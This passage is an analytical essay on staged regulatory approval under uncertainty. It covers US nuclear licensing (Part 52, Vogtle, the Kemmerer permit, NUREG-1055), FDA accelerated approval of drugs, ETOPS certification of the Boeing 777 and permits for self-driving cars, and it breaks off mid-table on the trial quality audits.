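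In 1989 the NRC adopted Part 52, a set of rules that moves most decisions ahead of construction. Under the original version, the NRC could certify a standard design for 15 years and approve a site for up to 20 years before any company proposed a particular plant. A company could then apply for a combined licence, which allows it to build the plant and, if it meets certain conditions, to operate it. The applicant has to supply a much more complete design than a construction permit requires, because the NRC makes its main safety finding before construction.

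The conditions for operation are a list of inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria, or ITAAC. Each item specifies a check and the required result, which might be that a pump delivers a stated flow at a stated pressure. Under the U.S. Code's *Construction permits and operating licenses*, the licence must contain criteria that are "necessary and sufficient" for reasonable assurance that the plant conforms to the licence and the law. "Sufficient" is a strong requirement, because a plant can pass every check and still have a serious flaw that the list doesn't cover.

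The eCFR's *Combined Licenses*, the online text of the current rules, allows the company to build at its own risk before the NRC has accepted the results of any checks. The company performs the checks, notifies the NRC when the plant meets each criterion, and must report any later information that materially undermines a result. The NRC has to ensure that the company does the checks, partly through its own inspections.

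The NRC publishes a notice at least 180 days before the planned loading of fuel, and people whose interests the plant may affect then have 60 days to request a hearing. Their request must show that the plant has missed or will miss a criterion, and that as a result there would not be reasonable assurance of adequate protection for the public. The commissioners decide whether to grant the hearing. Even if they grant it, they must let the plant run in the meantime when they find reasonable assurance that the public will be adequately protected.

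This system partly meets Douglas's objection. The NRC judges the design while the company can still abandon the project fairly cheaply. After construction, the remaining question is usually narrow, such as whether the pump delivered the required flow, and officials would find it hard to relax a number they set years earlier. But by the time the plant starts, the main safety finding may be years old.

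### New information after the licence

If geologists discover an active fault near a plant in its fourth year of construction, the plant may still meet every criterion, because the company has built exactly what the licence describes. Citizens' groups argued that the law entitled them to a hearing on such discoveries before a plant starts operating.

In *Nuclear Information and Resource Service v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1990), three D.C. Circuit judges agreed that significant new information about whether a plant would operate in conformity with the Atomic Energy Act had to remain open to a hearing. The statute required the NRC to find, after construction, that the plant would conform both with its licence and with the Act, but Part 52 treated conformity with the licence as proof of conformity with the Act. The judges' examples of new information included experience with similar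 plants, new knowledge of earthquakes or weather at the site, and changes in the local population.

The full D.C. Circuit reheard the case and upheld Part 52 in 1992, in an opinion by Judge Sentelle, who had been on the 1990 panel. The court held that the law guaranteed a hearing on every material issue at some point in the process, but not a second hearing after construction. Anyone with new information could petition the NRC to change the licence, and a court could review a refusal. Judge Wald, who had written the 1990 opinion, dissented. She objected that people would have no right to a hearing even if they could show that new circumstances had made a plant unsafe. She also noted that the dispute was nearly moot, because both houses of Congress had approved legislation to streamline licensing. Congress added combined licences to the statute later that year.

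Under the current rules, someone who learned of the new fault would therefore file a petition. Before the company starts the activity the petition concerns, such as loading fuel, the NRC must decide whether immediate action is necessary. Even if the NRC grants the petition, fuel loading can go ahead unless the agency makes its order effective immediately. Part 53, the NRC's newer set of licensing rules for reactors, also limits the hearing before operation to the acceptance criteria, according to the eCFR.

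A right to petition is weaker than a right to a hearing, because the NRC decides whether anyone gets to test the evidence. But an unlimited right to reopen the design would bring back much of the uncertainty that combined licensing was meant to remove. The 1990 ruling was a reasonable compromise, since it covered only significant new information and left the NRC to define the threshold.

### The Vogtle dissent

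The first combined licences raised this problem almost at once. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to core damage and large releases of radiation at Japan's Fukushima Dai-ichi plant. Less than a year later, the NRC authorised two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia while it was still deciding what to change in response to Fukushima. Its chairman, Gregory Jaczko, cast the only vote against.

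Jaczko agreed that the staff's review was sufficient under the rules in force before the accident. He objected that the licences contained no binding requirement to make the Fukushima improvements before operation. The NRC had said in 2011 that it need not halt licensing, because there would be enough time to apply any new requirements before new plants started. In his view, this assurance obliged the NRC to write the requirement into the licences.

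He gave two reasons why an expectation was not enough. Under the NRC's backfit rules, the owner of a licensed plant can often avoid a new safety requirement on grounds such as cost, unless the NRC considers it necessary for adequate protection. The NRC also had a poor record of enforcing fixes promptly. Problems with fire protection and with debris that could block emergency cooling had remained unresolved for decades.

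The NRC staff declined to draft the condition that Jaczko wanted. They said they did not have enough information to write a workable one, and that any condition must not suggest the staff lacked reasonable assurance when the NRC issued the licences. Jaczko replied that the commissioners, not the staff, had to decide whether reasonable assurance existed. To show that the NRC could impose a condition before settling its details, he cited the aftermath of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. A licence issued in April 1980 for the North Anna plant in Virginia required improvements "to the satisfaction of the Commission", and the NRC published the precise details later.

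The practical difference between the two sides was narrower than it may seem, because the NRC could impose anything necessary for adequate protection with or without a condition. The condition would have mattered for improvements below that threshold, and for any that the owner might delay. For those, Jaczko had the better argument, because the company expected to finish building in 2016, the same year the NRC planned to complete its Fukushima work. But the company would have had to accept a condition without knowing everything it required, and ITAAC are supposed to prevent that kind of uncertainty. The first of the two reactors did not enter commercial operation until 2023.

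### Britain's interim design acceptance

In December 2011, British regulators gave the Westinghouse AP1000 reactor an interim design acceptance and published a list of 51 issues that Westinghouse still had to resolve. They also gave an interim acceptance to a competing French design, the EPR, with 31 issues.

An interim acceptance did not authorise anyone to build. The regulators said they would not allow construction of the safety-related nuclear buildings until the designers had closed the issues. The companies behind the EPR closed theirs in about a year. Westinghouse, which had no British customer at the time, paused its work and received full acceptance only in 2017.

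The NRC authorised construction of AP1000s two months after the British regulators listed 51 open issues with the design. The two countries ask designers for different evidence, so the list doesn't show that the American decision was wrong. But the British approach made it easier for outsiders to see what remained unsettled. It also created less of the momentum that Douglas feared, because an unresolved issue delayed a design on paper rather than a half-built plant.

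### The Kemmerer permit

The older two-step route remains available alongside Part 52. In March 2026 the NRC used the two-step route to approve construction of Kemmerer Unit 1 in Wyoming, a sodium-cooled fast reactor designed by TerraPower. According to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2026), Kemmerer is the first commercial power reactor not cooled by ordinary water to receive a construction permit under those rules in more than 50 years.

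The NRC found that TerraPower's subsidiary, US SFR Owner, had described the design adequately and was qualified to build the plant, and that the site was suitable. It also found reasonable assurance that the company would resolve the open safety questions by 28 February 2031, the latest date for completing the plant. The order states that this decision "does not constitute approval of the design". The company had not asked for approval of any safety feature, so the NRC staff made no finding on whether any was safe.

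One of the largest uncertainties concerns the heat exchangers, where hot sodium heats the molten salt. The two may react if they mix. The company intends to rule out such a reaction or show that any credible failure would involve only a negligible amount of material, but it needs more research to support the final design. Sodium also burns in air and reacts with water and concrete, so the plant needs fire protection that ordinary reactors don't have. Its details depend on the final layout.

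The advisory committee on reactor safety supported the permit but listed other matters to resolve at the operating licence stage, including the reactor's response to a sudden rise in power, proof that the passive cooling works, earthquake design, and the size of the safety margins. King (2025) gives this list and the staff's case for the permit in *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing*.

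The evidence was mostly analysis of a preliminary design. The staff reviewed the company's safety report and 13 supporting technical reports, and audited further material. The commissioners considered whether the staff's review was adequate and its findings reasonable, but did not repeat the review. They also put nine written questions to the staff and the company. In the Detroit case the unions' lawyers could cross-examine witnesses, but here nobody did, because no outside party had petitioned to intervene. The review took less than 18 months, nine months less than planned, according to Power Magazine's *A Historic First*. The staff said it saved some of that time by sending the agency's lawyers only the sections it thought carried the greatest risk.

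US SFR Owner had no construction record because TerraPower had created it for this project. King reports that the NRC staff found it technically qualified based on its agreements with its parent, and that the NRC had never faced that question before. The finding therefore depends on TerraPower continuing to supply the people and expertise.

The permit itself, the NRC's *Construction Permit No. CPAR-1*, contains several binding conditions. The company must

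- create and document, before construction starts, a position responsible for overseeing quality assurance, with enough independence from cost and schedule,
- report every year on its research into the heat exchangers and sodium-salt reactions, starting by the end of 2026,
- report every year on how its materials withstand heat, chemicals and radiation,
- map the geology exposed by its excavations and tell the NRC when the results are available.

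The annual reports should help the NRC spot trouble before the company applies to operate. But the permit does not require the research to reach any particular result before completion. If the 2028 report were discouraging, construction could continue unless the NRC stepped in, as it did when it suspended a licence for California's Diablo Canyon plant in 1981. The company cannot operate the reactor until the NRC finds that the final design gives reasonable assurance of safety. Unlike a combined licence, the permit has no list of acceptance criteria.

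The company's method of analysing safety creates another risk. Kemmerer is the first power reactor to base its whole safety case on a process in which estimates of accident risk help determine each component's safety class. A component's class may change as the estimates improve. The staff and the company agree that they would consider amending the permit if a component moved to a lower class. A move to a higher class could be harder to handle if the component were already installed, because the builder might not have kept the quality records that class requires.

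Douglas's concern about momentum applies here too. The Department of Energy has offered up to $2 billion towards the project, about four times the estimated cost of the Detroit reactor after adjusting for inflation. The NRC is still not allowed to count that money in favour of an operating licence, but by 2031 a refusal would strand a large public investment as well as a private one. More reassuringly, the turbines and salt tanks are physically separate from the reactor. The NRC does not expect a failure in them to affect reactor safety, so fewer parts of the plant depend on the final finding.

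### Other changes in 2026

Another construction-permit case in 2026, besides Kemmerer, was Long Mott, a planned plant in Texas that would use gas-cooled reactors. The NRC's *Commission Orders for 2026* (2026) lists an order in that case dated 7 August.

The licensing overhaul that the NRC proposed in July would add a form of staging between one plant and the next, because only repeat plants could use Appendix T in place of Appendix B. Kemmerer could not use Appendix T because it is the first of its kind, but a second plant with the same safety equipment could. The NRC would then need to know that the first plant had performed well, not just that it had received a licence. Until the NRC adopts the proposal, Appendix B still applies to both. Kemmerer's permit also binds its owner to any rules that take effect later, so the requirements could change during construction.

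## Accepting substitute evidence for drugs, aircraft and self-driving cars

The owner of the Kemmerer plant cannot run the reactor until it has resolved the open safety questions. Drug regulators sometimes go further and let a company sell a drug for years before any trial has shown that it helps patients. Aviation and road authorities have also accepted other evidence in place of a track record, with mixed results.

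### Accelerated approval of drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally wants evidence that a drug helps patients live longer, feel better or function better, but a trial that measures this directly can take many years. For serious conditions only, the FDA can instead grant accelerated approval, which dates from the AIDS crisis. This relies on a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement such as tumour shrinkage that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients do benefit.

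Early access can save lives. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites an estimate that accelerated approval of cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life among 911,000 patients by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each. Merck credits the pathway with getting its cancer drug Keytruda to patients about three years sooner.

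A surrogate measure can improve even when the patient doesn't. The FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it seemed to delay tumour growth. Four later trials failed to confirm this or to show longer survival, and the FDA withdrew the approval for breast cancer in 2011. Deaths caused by the treatment were part of the reason patients lived no longer. Measuring tumour growth doesn't detect such side effects because it tracks only the drug's intended effect.

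The regulator also has to decide how large a change in the surrogate is enough. Exondys 51 treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease, by raising levels of the protein dystrophin. Key FDA staff thought a level of at least 10 percent of normal would be reasonably likely to help. The FDA approved the drug in 2016 even though patients in trials reached less than 1 percent and did no better on a walking test.

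### How many approvals held up

Several studies have tracked the outcomes of accelerated approvals. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* has the largest sample of cancer drugs. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* examined a smaller group with more than five years of follow-up, and *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* covered approvals with Medicare spending data. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported on a study of drugs for other diseases. The cancer studies count each approved use separately, so one drug can appear several times.

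| Sample | Converted to regular approval | Withdrawn | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 cancer uses approved 1992–2022, as of August 2024 | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| 46 cancer uses approved 2013–2017, followed for more than five years | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| 90 cancer uses approved 2012–2020 | 57% | 18% | 26% |
| 50 products for diseases other than cancer | 38% | 6% | 56% |

In the largest sample, between 61 and 81 percent of approvals will eventually convert, depending on what happens to the unresolved ones. Those will probably do worse than the resolved ones, because good results tend to arrive sooner. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that confirmatory trials showing a high clinical benefit took a median of 2.34 years, compared with 3.91 years for the others.

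Conversion also doesn't always mean that a drug helps patients live longer or better, since the FDA can convert an approval based on another surrogate. Of the 46 uses with more than five years of follow-up, 29 became regular approvals but only 20 had shown longer survival or better quality of life, so at least nine converted without showing either. Some of those drugs may still work, because in many cancer trials patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their disease gets worse, which can hide a gain in survival.

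### The 2022 reform

Once a drug is on sale, patients have little reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo. In late 2022 Congress therefore let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval. The FDA can also set enrolment targets and deadlines, and withdraw approval through a faster procedure. Companies must report on their trials about every 180 days instead of every year.

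The FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) explains how the agency plans to use this power. A trial counts as under way if

- its target completion date is consistent with diligent work,
- the company's progress and plans give enough assurance that it will finish on time,
- it has started enrolling patients.

If the FDA expects recruitment to be especially hard after approval, it may require full enrolment beforehand. It may also waive the requirement for some rare diseases, or when a trial has to wait for an event such as an outbreak. The FDA still listed this guidance as a draft in May 2026.

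Forzinity shows why the FDA might want exceptions to a rule that confirmatory trials must start before approval. The drug treats Barth syndrome, a genetic disorder that affects fewer than 150 living Americans. Its small developer had planned to pay for the confirmatory trial by selling a voucher for faster FDA review, which it would receive only if the drug was approved. The FDA approved the drug in September 2025 and required the company to begin enrolment in early 2026. A strict rule could have left the company without the money for the trial and patients without the drug.

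Some signs suggest that the system has improved. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the FDA has withdrawn 25 approvals for cancer uses since 2021, compared with six between 1999 and 2021. The average time for an accelerated cancer approval to convert to regular approval fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024. But much of the second period came before the reform. If the periods refer to the date of accelerated approval, the recent average is also too low, because a drug approved in 2023 could count only if its trial finished quickly.

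Companies can also avoid the confirmatory trial by getting regular approval on a surrogate. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a study by Shkabari and colleagues of 385 approvals of adult cancer drugs from 2006 to 2025. Most surrogate-based approvals in recent years were regular ones. The share of all approvals that relied on tumour response rose from 10 percent in 2006–2010 to 42.6 percent in 2021–2025. The study doesn't show that the reform caused this, but its findings mean that counts of accelerated approvals leave out many drugs with the same gap in evidence.

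### Europe's one-year authorisations

The European Union's equivalent, conditional marketing authorisation, lasts one year at a time. The company has to apply for renewal and report on the studies it is required to complete, whereas a US accelerated approval continues until the FDA or the company ends it. Both systems cover gene therapies, for which early evidence is often indirect. *Addressing Efficacy Uncertainties in Expedited Programs for Gene Therapy Products* found that six of the eight gene therapies with US accelerated approval relied on a biological marker or tumour response.

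Removing a drug that doesn't work can be slow even when its authorisation must be renewed every year. Translarna, another Duchenne drug, received conditional authorisation in 2014. In September 2023 the European Medicines Agency's expert committee recommended against renewing it, because later studies had not confirmed that it worked. After a re-examination and further reviews, the European Commission ended the authorisation in March 2025, 18 months after the first recommendation. In the US, companies have contested only three withdrawals of accelerated approval. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, these took 11, 30 and 7 months, the last under the new faster procedure.

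The EU acted sooner than the FDA on Ocaliva, a liver drug whose confirmatory trial failed. It revoked the conditional authorisation in 2024, although the company briefly delayed this in court. The FDA refused regular approval but left the drug on sale until 2025, when it found more safety problems and asked the company to withdraw it.

EU negotiators reached a provisional deal on a wider overhaul of medicines law in December 2025. Annual renewal still applies until new rules replace it.

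### The Boeing 777's first day

For many years, US airlines could not fly a two-engine aircraft more than an hour from an airport without special permission, in case an engine failed. The FAA extended this limit as experience accumulated. The FAA's *207-Minute Extended Range Operations With Two-Engine Aircraft (ETOPS)* (2000) describes how flights across the North Atlantic began with a limit of 75 minutes, later raised to 120. In 1988 the FAA created a way to qualify for 180 minutes. A new aircraft type normally needed 250,000 engine-hours of service to qualify for 120 minutes, then a year of flights at that limit to qualify for 180.

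Boeing wanted the 777 approved, from its first day in service, to fly routes up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport. The reliability standard for this limit was at most 0.02 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, or one per 50,000 hours. At that rate, if one engine stops, the chance that the other stops during a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 17,000. This assumes that the two failures are independent. The risk is much higher if a mechanic makes the same mistake on both engines.

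The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) for the 777 replaced the usual service record with five elements:

- **Design.** Earlier rules required only that an aircraft could fly safely after an engine shutdown. The 777's engines also had to be free, as far as the designers could manage, of faults that cause shutdowns.
- **Lessons from earlier aircraft.** Boeing had to review relevant problems on its previous models and show how the new design prevented them.
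- **Tests.** One engine of each type had to run through 3,000 simulated flights. For each engine type, an aircraft also had to make 1,000 flights like those of an airline, with crews and mechanics following the normal manuals.
- **Reliability in testing.** Failures during the flight tests had to be similar in type and frequency to those on aircraft that already had 180-minute approval.
- **Problem tracking.** Boeing had to fix significant problems before approval and keep reporting new ones for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours in service. During that time, a test engine of each type had to stay ahead of the most heavily used engines in the fleet, so that faults would appear on the test engine first.

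The conditions also required Boeing to have programmes to catch mistakes in maintenance, flight operations and manufacturing. An FAA board with specialists from several offices reviewed the results.

Two commenters opposed 180-minute approval without any airline experience. One suggested starting at 120 minutes and moving to 180 after 20,000 engine-hours for engines derived from existing technology, or 50,000 for new technology. Another commenter objected that no test programme could statistically demonstrate such high reliability. The FAA agreed that testing could not do this but kept its plan.

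According to Flight International, the 777 had flown about 3,670 hours in tests by the end of May 1995, or 7,340 engine-hours. Even if no engine had shut down in that time, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.41 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, about 20 times the limit. A record of 250,000 engine-hours without a shutdown would have lowered the bound to 0.012.

The FAA relied instead on the pattern of past failures. On earlier aircraft approved for long-range flights, 99 percent of the problems that caused shutdowns had appeared within 3,000 flights. A demanding test of that length should therefore reveal most design faults, even though it provides little information about the exact failure rate. This reasoning is weaker for faults that affect only some engines, such as a badly fitted seal, because the test engine may not have them.

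The FAA approved the 777 with Pratt & Whitney engines for 180 minutes on 30 May 1995, about a week before its first commercial flight. European authorities planned to allow only 120 minutes at first.

### How the engines performed

None of the 777's three engine types had an in-flight shutdown during its first year in service. Norris and Kingsley-Jones reported that more than 40 percent of the first year's flights with the Pratt & Whitney engine used the long-range permission. The highest 12-month averages were 0.018 shutdowns per 1,000 hours for Pratt & Whitney, 0.016 for Rolls-Royce and 0.021 for General Electric, according to an FAA review in the Federal Register (2003). Only the General Electric engine exceeded the 0.02 standard, and only for one month.

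The FAA was nevertheless worried at the time, because significant design problems appeared on all three engine types after approval. Its review lists 24 engine events between 1995 and 1998, including oil leaks, cracked parts and aborted take-offs. Some could have led to shutdowns under other circumstances. Not all of the events were caused by design problems; in one case, someone had left a plastic shipping cap in an oil line.

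The tests had produced clues to many of these failures. After the 3,000-flight tests, the manufacturers took the engines apart and found parts in abnormal condition, but classed these findings as minor deviations. The same conditions later caused shutdowns and diversions in service. The FAA concluded that a more thorough inspection could have revealed most of the early failure modes, and in 2003 it required a full teardown and analysis for new 777 versions. It also replaced the 1,000-flight requirement with longer flights and emergency diversions, because only 91 of the original 1,000 flights had lasted two hours or more.

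Another Boeing aircraft, the 737 Next Generation, shows that a clean early record can be misleading. Boeing completed many of the same steps but not the 1,000-flight test, and the FAA agreed to consider 120-minute approval after just 15,000 engine-hours of service. The fleet passed that mark in April 1998 without a shutdown. The engines began to fail before the FAA had finished its assessment, with six shutdowns between May and July. The shutdown rate peaked at 0.085 per 1,000 hours, above the 0.05 limit for 120-minute approval.

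This risk was predictable from simple statistics. After 15,000 hours without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the shutdown rate is 0.2 per 1,000 hours, four times the limit. The first shutdown came at about 30,000 hours, when the bound was still 0.1. The fleet was also growing so fast that new failures occurred before engineers could fix the earlier ones. The FAA approved the aircraft about a year after it entered service, when it had more than 300,000 engine-hours and a shutdown rate of 0.020 per 1,000 hours.

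The FAA concluded that a lack of failures in testing doesn't prove a design is ready, and that problem tracking has to make up for the remaining uncertainty. This worked for the 777 partly because its fleet was small at first. The manufacturers also had decades of engine failures to learn from, unlike the makers of the 787's lithium-ion batteries.

The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) made early approval available to other aircraft. Under this rule, the FAA will not revoke an airline's permission solely because its engine shutdown rate is high. A ten-aircraft fleet might accumulate 73,000 engine-hours in a year, so one shutdown would give it a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours, above the 0.01 limit for flights beyond 180 minutes. But if several shutdowns have a common cause, the FAA may shorten the permitted diversion time or revoke the approval until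 the airline fixes the problem.

Later engines did much better than the standard. GE (2005) reported a rate of 0.003 for one later version of its 777 engine. Airlines still have to gain experience in stages. According to AIN's *Boeing To Offer up to 330-Minute ETOPS on 777* (2011), an airline must fly 240-minute routes for a year before it can start 330-minute ones.

### Permits for self-driving cars

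California adopted new rules for self-driving vehicles on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that a company must test first with a safety driver and then without one before applying for commercial deployment. Each testing stage requires 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that heavy trucks could not get permits under the old rules.

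Robotaxi companies also need permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. In 2020 the Commission decided that they could charge fares only after reaching the deployment stage.

The required mileage is too short to provide much evidence about serious accidents. If a car drives 50,000 miles without a crash, the 95 percent upper bound on its crash rate is one per 17,000 miles, while fatal crashes involving human drivers are thousands of times rarer. The test can expose a car that drives badly, but most of the evidence has to come from the safety case, a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe.

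California's Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict a company's fleet size, area, speed or operation in bad weather, so it has options short of a suspension like the one it imposed on the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023. Companies must also report system failures, hard braking and stranded vehicles. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

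Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires approval of the vehicle and the organisations responsible for it. The vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally. A company must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives and show that it has the ability and money to do so. If nobody in the vehicle is responsible for it, the operator needs a licence too. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027 and to offer permits for trials of passenger services from spring 2026. A trial that resembles a taxi service also needs the consent of the local licensing authority.

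Since 2021, United Nations Regulation 157 has covered automated systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. A later amendment raised their maximum speed from 60 to 130 kilometres per hour. Authorities in countries that apply the regulation test the vehicle and audit the manufacturer's safety management system. The manufacturer must show that it has processes for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life, follows them, and monitors its cars on the road. The audit can reveal that a manufacturer has no way to learn from incidents, but only the tests show how the car behaves.

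In January 2026, a UN working party agreed on a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving, with a vote planned for June. The draft combines an audit, a safety case, tests and monitoring in service. New UN vehicle regulations normally take effect at least six months after governments receive notice, so this one could not apply before the end of 2026.

In 2025 researchers at Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi service in the US, reported that its cars had significantly fewer injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. But Waymo was studying its own cars, in the few cities where it operates, and they had driven only about a fifth of the distance needed for a claim about deaths, by RAND's calculation.

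### Who pays when the evidence is late

Confirmatory drug trials often run late. Deshmukh and colleagues examined 177 of them, for drugs approved between 2012 and mid-2021, and RAPS reports that 54 percent missed their deadlines. The company can usually keep selling the drug in the meantime, so the delay mainly hurts patients and insurers.

Many patients may take an ineffective drug before anyone finds out. Hwang and colleagues studied four cancer uses that later lost approval. According to Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025), the first negative trial results became public between 12 and 113 months after approval. RAPS describes another study, of three drugs that later lost approval for certain cancers. Before then, more than a quarter of patients with those cancers received one of the drugs instead of standard treatment. A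 monitoring board can stop a trial if a drug seems to be harming participants, but patients outside the trial have no such protection.

Sarepta still sells its drug Exondys 51, although it missed the deadline for confirmatory data. In November 2025 it published results for two similar drugs. After 96 weeks, patients taking them were not significantly better at climbing stairs than patients on placebo. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the company still plans to seek full approval.

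Patients and their families sometimes oppose a regulator's efforts to restrict a treatment. After several people died of liver failure following treatment with Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne, the FDA demanded that the company stop shipping it. Parents campaigned to restore access, and the FDA again allowed treatment for patients who could still walk. Families facing a fatal disease may reasonably accept a risk that others would refuse, but without good trials they can't know how much the treatment helps.

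Evidence is easier to collect after approval for aircraft than for drugs because normal flights produce it. An engine shutdown is obvious, and the manufacturer has to report it. A doctor usually can't tell whether a cancer drug has prolonged a patient's life without a comparison to similar patients who did not take it. Even after years of sales, it may therefore be unclear whether the drug prolongs life unless someone pays for a trial.

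In California, a self-driving car company can't advance from testing until it has driven the required miles, so it bears the cost of any delay. After deployment, it can earn money while its safety record is still short. Pedestrians and other drivers then share the risk, though unlike patients they have not chosen to take part. The DMV can reduce that risk by limiting the fleet until the company has better evidence.

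## Judging the applicant's organisation before its product exists

Drug and aircraft regulators usually have a product to test, even if nobody has used it for long. A company that applies to build a reactor may have only a preliminary design and a plan for managing the work, so a lot depends on whether it can carry out the plan. By the early 1980s it was clear that the NRC had misjudged several such companies, and Congress ordered a study of how to improve quality assurance at plants under construction.

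In 1984 the NRC staff published NUREG-1055, *Improving Quality and the Assurance of Quality in the Design and Construction*, by Altman, Ankrum and Brach. The staff wanted to know why some projects had major quality failures and others did not, and why the utilities and the NRC had been slow to notice the failures. NRC teams visited three projects with major failures (Marble Hill, South Texas and Diablo Canyon) and three without (Vogtle, St. Lucie 2 and Palo Verde). The staff used a consultant's review of management at a fourth failed project, Zimmer, and studied a fifth, Midland, in less depth. They left out Byron because its licence was still in dispute.

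The visits relied on interviews more than on records. The NRC's *Quality Assurance Case Study Working Paper Case B* (1983) describes a visit to one successful project, where six people spent five days on site and interviewed about 50 staff. The paper doesn't name the project, but its details match Vogtle.

### Marble Hill, Midland and Zimmer

In *Quality Assurance for Nuclear Plants Under Construction*, senior NRC official Dircks (1981) told a House subcommittee what had gone wrong at the troubled plants.

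In 1979, a concrete worker at the Marble Hill nuclear plant in Indiana alleged that crews were improperly patching holes and other defects in the concrete. NRC investigators confirmed this, and other inspectors found piping that did not comply with the industry code. Safety-related work stopped in August 1979 and did not resume until December 1980. The utility, Public Service of Indiana, was managing construction itself although it had never built a reactor.

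At Midland in Michigan, the building for the emergency diesel generators began sinking too far in 1978 because workers had not properly compacted the soil beneath it. The same problem affected other safety-related structures. Neither the utility nor its contractors had adequately supervised the work.

At the Zimmer nuclear plant in Ohio, the NRC interviewed about 100 people and found that the company could not trace some materials and had unreliable quality records. Most of the NRC's own tests of the hardware found nothing wrong, but the company still had to show that the rest of the plant was sound. Altman and colleagues report that the cost of doing so apparently led the owners to convert Zimmer to burn coal.

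None of the three ever ran as a nuclear plant.

### Management as the root cause

Altman and colleagues concluded that poor management by the utilities was the root cause of the major failures. Bad workmanship contributed, but they thought it mostly resulted from management problems. A skilled welder can't do good work if the drawings keep changing, the right materials haven't arrived and the supervisor cares only about speed.

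Inexperience made these problems more likely. Three of the four utilities in the main group of failures were building their first reactor. They had successfully built coal, oil or gas plants and expected nuclear construction to be similar. One chief executive called his company's planned reactor "just another tea kettle". Another utility had built about twenty conventional plants, all on time and within budget, without any formal quality programme. For its nuclear plant, it kept several of the same contractors and again insisted on fixed-price contracts.

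The NRC's screening did not catch this. Before granting a construction permit, the agency looked mainly at technical questions and the company's finances, not at whether its managers could run such a project. After quality problems came to light at one plant, the NRC required the company to demonstrate its ability before restarting work, though it had accepted statements of intent for the original permit.

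Once construction began, NRC inspectors focused on "form and paper" at the expense of finished work. They checked that a company had a quality manual and an independent quality manager, but often did not check whether anyone acted on the manager's findings. The agency also budgeted only about one and a half staff years annually for direct inspection of each reactor under construction, enough to examine at most 1 or 2 percent of the safety-related work.

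Different inspectors visited at different times, and nobody combined their findings. The NRC was also slower to act on problems at unfinished plants, because a reactor without fuel endangered nobody and officials expected testing before start-up to reveal any serious defects. Several major failures became clear only after workers or other outsiders made allegations and the NRC sent in a full team.

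### The five alternatives

Congress had asked the NRC to consider five specific changes. The staff's answers were:

1. **More prescriptive design criteria.** The staff rejected this because it would not have reduced the problems at any of the five troubled plants. They thought it would help more to finish most of the design before construction and make fewer changes afterwards.
2. **Making permits conditional on proof of management ability.** The staff supported this and wanted proof both before and after the NRC issued the permit.
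3. **Better audits by professional bodies.** The staff welcomed these as a supplement to NRC inspections. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry had founded after Three Mile Island, ran the most comprehensive ones. But it examined less of the installed hardware than the NRC's special inspection teams did, and it could not legally force a company to fix anything.
4. **Improving the NRC's own programme.** The staff recommended more team inspections, earlier use of resident inspectors (who work at one site full-time), and more attention to management and finished work.
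5. **Requiring independent audits.** The staff supported this for future plants and for those already under construction.

The second and fifth proposals would have changed the permit system most.

### A second test after the permit

Under the second proposal, the NRC would first examine the managers' ability and the nuclear experience of the whole project team, with advice from a new expert board. Between 12 and 20 months into construction, the company would have to show that it was managing the project and its quality programme effectively, and it would have to show this again about every two years. The NRC could suspend the permit after repeated failures, but would not necessarily do so after a single poor result.

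Altman and colleagues called the first demonstration a "trip-wire". They chose the date to give the company time to put its programme into practice, but not enough for bad habits to take hold. Marble Hill shut down 16 months after receiving its permit, so an audit at 20 months would have come too late there.

This approach is attractive because it replaces a prediction with evidence. Before construction, a company can show only plans, staff and past projects. A year later it has poured concrete and rejected some deliveries, and an auditor can see how it handled its first mistakes. Knowing from the start that the test was coming would also give the company a reason to hire enough qualified people early.

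It would also be a form of staged approval that tests the organisation rather than the reactor. Justice Douglas's worry about momentum in the Detroit case is less serious here because the company would have spent only a fraction of the total cost. But an NRC official who had recently found the managers capable might still be reluctant to reverse that judgement. The staff preferred an outside auditor for the first test because the audit would also be an independent check on the NRC's own screening and inspections.

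### The four trial audits

The staff tested the fifth proposal at four plants. Each utility took part voluntarily and chose its own auditor. The NRC then examined the auditors' methods and findings.

| Plant | Auditor | Hours of work | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marble Hill | Torrey Pines Technology | 8,000 | Design and management |
| Midland | TERA | About 20,000 by September 1983, with the audit unfinished | Quality assurance and management |
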